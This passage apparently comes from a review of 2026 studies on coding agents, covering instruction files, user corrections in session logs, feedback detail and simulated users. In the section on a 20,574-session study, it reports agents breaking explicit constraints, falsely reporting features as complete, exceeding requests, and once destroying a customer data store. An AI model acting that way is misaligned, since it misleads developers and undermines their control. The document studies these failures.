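Developers often write instruction files hoping to get better code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help, using four combinations of agent and model. The agents worked on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 from CtxBench, a new benchmark drawn from 12 Python projects whose developers had added an instruction file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed hidden tests.

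Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on CtxBench. Files from the developers raised it by 2.4% on CtxBench. None of these changes was statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 21% of the time. McMillan cites an earlier version of the study as finding that the files tend to reduce success, but the current version doesn't show a significant effect in either direction.

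The instruction files made the agents more expensive to run, with costs rising by 20% and 23% on the two benchmarks when a model wrote the files. Agents with a file ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Many instruction files include an overview of the project, but they didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared agents that got no context file, agents that got the whole file in their prompt, and agents that got wiki pages they could open when needed. Khatri ran each task three times under each condition, for 288 scored runs.

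| Information available | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small and inconsistent, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Running the same tasks more times would add little, because on most tasks the agents either passed every run or failed every run.

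The failed runs Khatri examined offer a better explanation for the result. In several near misses, the agent wasn't missing any fact that an instruction file could have supplied. In one, it had to renew a login token before the token expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built the right optimisation but introduced a bug. When Khatri reran two of the near misses with the project's real instruction file in the prompt, the file didn't turn a consistent failure into a success for either agent.

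### Obeying an instruction and solving a task

Agents do act on these files, despite the null results. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap may arise because projects whose files mention uv are more likely to use it already. McMillan's arbitrary comment is clearer evidence, because it appeared in none of the 1,669 functions that agents wrote without the file.

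A project's file can change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds. In Khatri's study, one such file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with the whole file in its prompt, and the average run was about 10 minutes shorter with the file. The comparison covers only a few tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

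Following an instruction improves a task score only if the test depends on it. Hidden tests usually check what a program does, not whether the agent used the preferred tool or cleaned up after itself. In TellOnce, violations fell sharply while task scores stayed about the same. Following preferences did raise scores in MultiSessionCollab, because the simulated user wouldn't accept help that didn't follow them.

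Task success is therefore the wrong measure for most stored corrections. If the office manager's script archives every old file on the drive, it might pass a test of whether it frees up space, even though it moved her contracts. An instruction file is worth having when it contains requirements that the agent can't discover from the project, which is close to what Gloaguen and colleagues recommend. "Skip the legal folder" meets that standard because the agent couldn't learn this from the folder itself. A description of how the drive is organised usually doesn't meet it, since the agent can inspect the drive.

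## How people correct coding agents in practice

An agent can learn only from the corrections users make. Much of the research on corrections uses simulated users, who read every reply and never lose patience. A real user, such as the office manager whose contracts have moved, might not notice the change, or might put them back herself without telling the agent. Recordings of real sessions better show what people do, although nearly all of them are of people who program.

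### Sessions recorded in SWE-chat

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had opted in to an open-source logging tool made by Entire.io. The tool saves each conversation, including the agent's edits and commands, to a separate branch of the project's repository. It also records which lines of each commit (a saved set of changes) came from the agent and which came from a person. The researchers find these logs by searching public GitHub repositories, and they remove personal details and passwords before releasing them.

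The April 2026 release had almost 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories, and about 85% of the sessions used Claude Code. By the September release, the collection had grown to 707 repositories.

Baumann and colleagues sort pushback, meaning messages in which the user resists or redirects the agent, into three kinds:

- In a correction, the user supplies missing information or changes the approach, as in "skip the legal folder".
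- In a rejection, she refuses or reverses the work without explaining what was wrong, as in "undo that".
- In a failure report, she says that something doesn't work, as in "it's still crashing".

An agent can take a requirement for the specification directly from a correction, but after a rejection or a failure report it has to infer the requirement or ask.

In the September release, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The April figures were 39% and 5%. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September, so the higher pushback figure probably reflects a different mix of sessions or different labelling rather than growing dissatisfaction.

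A message can also count as pushback when the agent made no error, as when a user changes her mind and writes "actually, let's do X instead." The labels are rough. A small model assigned them, and on 100 test messages it agreed with people 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on which kind it was.

Agents seldom asked for clarification before making mistakes. In the April release, Claude Code stopped to ask in 1.4% of turns, and users pushed back almost 30 times as often. Users most often interrupted just after the agent left planning mode (32% of interruptions). Many users apparently step in when a plan is finished, which a specification loop relies on them to do.

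The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who had a stable goal and corrected how the agent carried it out. Users who changed the goal accounted for only 5% to 10% of sessions in the April release. Most corrections should therefore change a few lines of a specification but not its purpose.

### How much of the code survived

Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' edits in order and checked which lines were still there when the user committed the code. 44% of the lines survived in the April release and 59.4% in the September release.

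Better agents may explain part of the rise, but users have also been delegating more. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. In the April release, 59% of agents' code survived in such sessions, compared with 38% where people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues point out that users who delegate everything may check less.

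Survival is an imperfect measure in other ways. A line that the user keeps but moves to another file counts as lost. But if she gives up and discards everything, the tool never commits the log, so most failed sessions are missing from the data.

Some sessions went badly even though the user kept correcting the agent. In one, the agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation setting because it never tested its assumption about which setting mattered. A better memory probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent had the corrections but was wrong about the code.

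### Misalignment in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger collection of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 (28%) came from an early part of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and mostly involved agents built into code editors.

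Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. The agent may have failed to do what the developer said or to understand what the developer meant. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 possible cases, and a second pass rejected almost half because the conversation didn't support them. Two experts checked a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of the sample to be genuine.

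A case can belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Marked tasks as done without the developer's approval |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Reported a feature as complete that failed when the developer tried it |
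| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the shape of the slides when asked why one was in landscape |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Used a command that didn't work in that system |

The study also attributes 36.5% of cases to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and 4.3% to it losing track of something established earlier. Ignoring instructions was thus far more common than forgetting, which is consistent with the experiments in which models broke constraints they could still recite.

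But the ratio probably understates forgetting. A log records the user's instruction, but it may not show whether the instruction was still in the model's context when the agent broke it. Compaction could have removed it, as happened to about a fifth of users' constraints in the SWE-chat summaries. Causes were also hard to judge, and the model's labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

### What the failures cost and who noticed them

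In 90.5% of cases, the developer lost only time and trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking the build. Only 11 cases (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse.

In one of those 11, a developer wanted to let customers log in without a password. The agent's configuration change replaced the store of customer accounts and destroyed the existing data. The developer objected furiously, but the agent's next change would have deleted the store again. The developer caught it in time, restored what was needed by hand, and told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

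By definition, every case in the study is a mistake that the developer noticed and objected to. The study therefore excludes mistakes that the agent fixed before the developer objected, mistakes that nobody noticed, and mistakes that the developer fixed without objecting.

This weakens one of the study's main findings. A resolution was visible in 9.3% of cases. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, while the developer took over in 5.5% and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching closely. They may well be right, but a sample made up of objections will always make self-correction look rare. The other problems didn't necessarily persist, since people seldom write back to confirm that something works.

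Problems also tended to recur in the same repository. After a session with a problem, the next session had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Agents may have repeated mistakes because they didn't retain corrections between sessions. But some projects are harder than others, and some developers object more readily, which would produce the same pattern.

Cases per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of this may come from a shift towards command-line agents, which had 0.051 cases per message, compared with 0.132 for agents in code editors. Over the same period, broken constraints made up a growing share of cases in both settings, while the share involving faulty code fell. This suggests that agents improved more slowly at following instructions than at writing working code. It doesn't show that they broke constraints more often, because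 cases per message fell overall.

### How much detail a correction needs

A user can tell an agent that something went wrong, or she can explain the problem and how to fix it. Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RECODE-H*, tested how much the additional detail helps. Their 102 tasks ask an agent to implement a method from a research paper inside the paper's existing code. After each attempt, the agent gets feedback at one of five levels, for up to ten rounds:

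- Level 0: the code failed, and the error log is available.
- Level 1: a short description of what went wrong.
- Level 2: an explanation of why it went wrong as well.
- Level 3: instructions in plain language for fixing it as well.
- Level 4: the correct code as well.

The table gives the share of tasks each model solved within ten rounds.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
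|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.4% | 45.1% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 5.9% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 19.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.8% | 26.5% | 43.1% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 27.5% | 34.3% | 47.1% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 24.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 48.0% |

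On average, describing the failure added 12 percentage points, and explaining the reason added another 11. Instructions for the fix added only 5, and nothing for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Supplying the correct code added 15, but a user who already has that code has little need for the agent.

A Level 1 message from the office manager would be "the contracts have gone". At Level 2 she would add that the script treats the legal folder like any other. The results suggest that she should focus on explaining what went wrong and why, and leave the repair to the agent. She can always say what went wrong, but she may not be able to say why without reading the code.

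GPT-5 failed to solve more than a quarter of the tasks even when it was shown the correct code, partly because models didn't always use the feedback. GPT-5 acted on 80% of it at Level 1 and 90% at Level 4, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 acted on less as the feedback became more detailed. The agent could also take only three actions per round, far fewer than a coding agent normally takes.

A model with access to the correct code wrote all of what Miao and colleagues call human feedback. People give worse explanations, and sometimes wrong ones. The models tested are also old, so the differences between levels are more useful than the scores.

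### Simulated users with a realistic manner

A model playing the user can be more realistic if it copies how real users write. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated user on SWE-chat's expert nitpickers. This simulated user starts with a vague request, writes short messages and reveals further requirements one at a time. It can read the agent's files but can't run the program.

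On 75 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% when it received the full instructions at once and 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Feng and colleagues found the opposite effect, but their software gave the agent more reliable feedback at each stage about what was still missing than this simulated user did.

The simulator caused some of the drop. A model labelled the reasons for failed runs, and about 12% of its labels were for requirements the simulated user never mentioned. About a third were for "forgotten" requirements, a label that also covers requirements the agent ignored.

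The user's manner had a fairly small effect. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the nitpicker with a neutral user who gave requirements when asked, four of the five models did better, but only by 3 to 7 points. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral user, still far below its score with full instructions.

### Rebuilding a user from a recording

Another approach is to model one particular person. A program can't just resend that person's old messages, because a new agent will act differently. For example, a complaint about committing code too early doesn't apply to an agent that waited.

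*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions. A simulated user knows the original user's goals and what prompted each of her messages. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user stays silent by default but can send a message. Stronger agents generally completed more tasks and needed fewer corrections.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) simulates a user whose messages can differ from the original ones. A model uses a recording to list what the user wanted, what would satisfy her and what led her to make each request. During a replay, the simulator compares the agent's latest work with this list, updates the status of each request and writes a reply in her style.

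Kim and colleagues used 89 recorded sessions to compare this simulator, SWE-WhatIf, with the other two and with a plain one that received only the user's goals. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. If a simulator behaves like the user, the second agent should succeed more often or need fewer messages. When SWE-WhatIf simulated the user, the second agent won 66.3% of comparisons. With the other three simulators, it won 51% to 56%, which is not clearly better than chance.

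This is a serious problem for experiments on corrections, because an agent that had learned to avoid a user's complaints would have scored little or no higher. But Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the winning simulator, and the SWE-INTERACT simulator had to work from their list of goals instead of the detailed task instructions it was built for.

They also had a model look for four kinds of error. The table gives the share of replays with at least one.

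| Simulator | Asked for something too early | Asked for extra work | Let the agent continue when the user had stepped in | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-INTERACT | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

Sixteen people then read replays of their own sessions, in which a simulator played them for up to three turns with each of three agents. They marked 49% of the simulator's replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Five found the simulator wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

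The ranking of agents also depended on how detailed the user's first request was. GPT-6 Sol came first of five models and Claude Opus 5.5 came third when the request was detailed, but they swapped places when it was brief. Each model attempted the 58 tasks only once, so the order could easily change if the tasks were run again, but a model that does well with a full specification may not be the best one for drafting it with the user.

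### Which way simulated users bias the results

Simulators probably make agents look better at handling corrections than they are with real people. A simulated user who reveals a requirement too early leaves the agent less to remember and less to redo. SWE-WhatIf's simulator reads every action the agent takes, so it can catch mistakes that a person skimming them might miss. Many simulated users work from a fixed list of preferences and state them clearly, whereas real corrections can be indirect. Agents also scored 3 to 7 points lower with the nitpicker than with the neutral user, which also suggests this, although on 75 tasks that difference is only a handful of tasks.

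Simulated users can make too few or too many corrections. SWE-Together's simulator often stayed passive where the real user had objected, which makes an agent seem to need less supervision than it does. Simulators that ask for extra work or keep insisting on a point exaggerate the burden on the user, as the strict ones in the experiments by Mehri and colleagues probably did. Comparisons between two agents are more reliable than absolute figures if the simulator treats both agents alike, but the test by Kim and colleagues suggests that it may not always do so.

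### People missing from the logs

These studies draw on many of the same sessions. SWE-Together took 48 of its 109 tasks from SWE-chat. SWE-WhatIf took 65 of its sessions from SWE-Together and the other 24 from SWE-chat, and SWE-INTERACT copied its user's manner from SWE-chat. TellOnce used separate recordings, all from one person. If the developers who opted in to logging are unusual, most of this evidence is unusual in the same way.

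The developers in these logs are likely to be unusual because they adopted a new tool early, work on public code and don't mind strangers reading their conversations. Company projects are largely absent, and agents may have more trouble with old, undocumented code. Expert developers can also say precisely what is wrong, so the corrections in the logs are probably more useful than those other users would give.

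Turning recorded sessions into tests narrows the selection further. Wu and colleagues kept fewer than 1% of their original sessions and excluded those whose main purpose depended on outside systems, such as deploying software. Yet 5 of the 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage that Tang and colleagues found involved outside systems. Replayed sessions are therefore a poor guide to how often agents cause serious harm.

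The office manager is unlikely to appear in any of these collections, since she has no public repository and can't read the script. She would report a missing folder, but if one budget.xlsx had overwritten another, she might not notice for months. Her session log would then contain no objection, so a study that counts objections would miss the failure.
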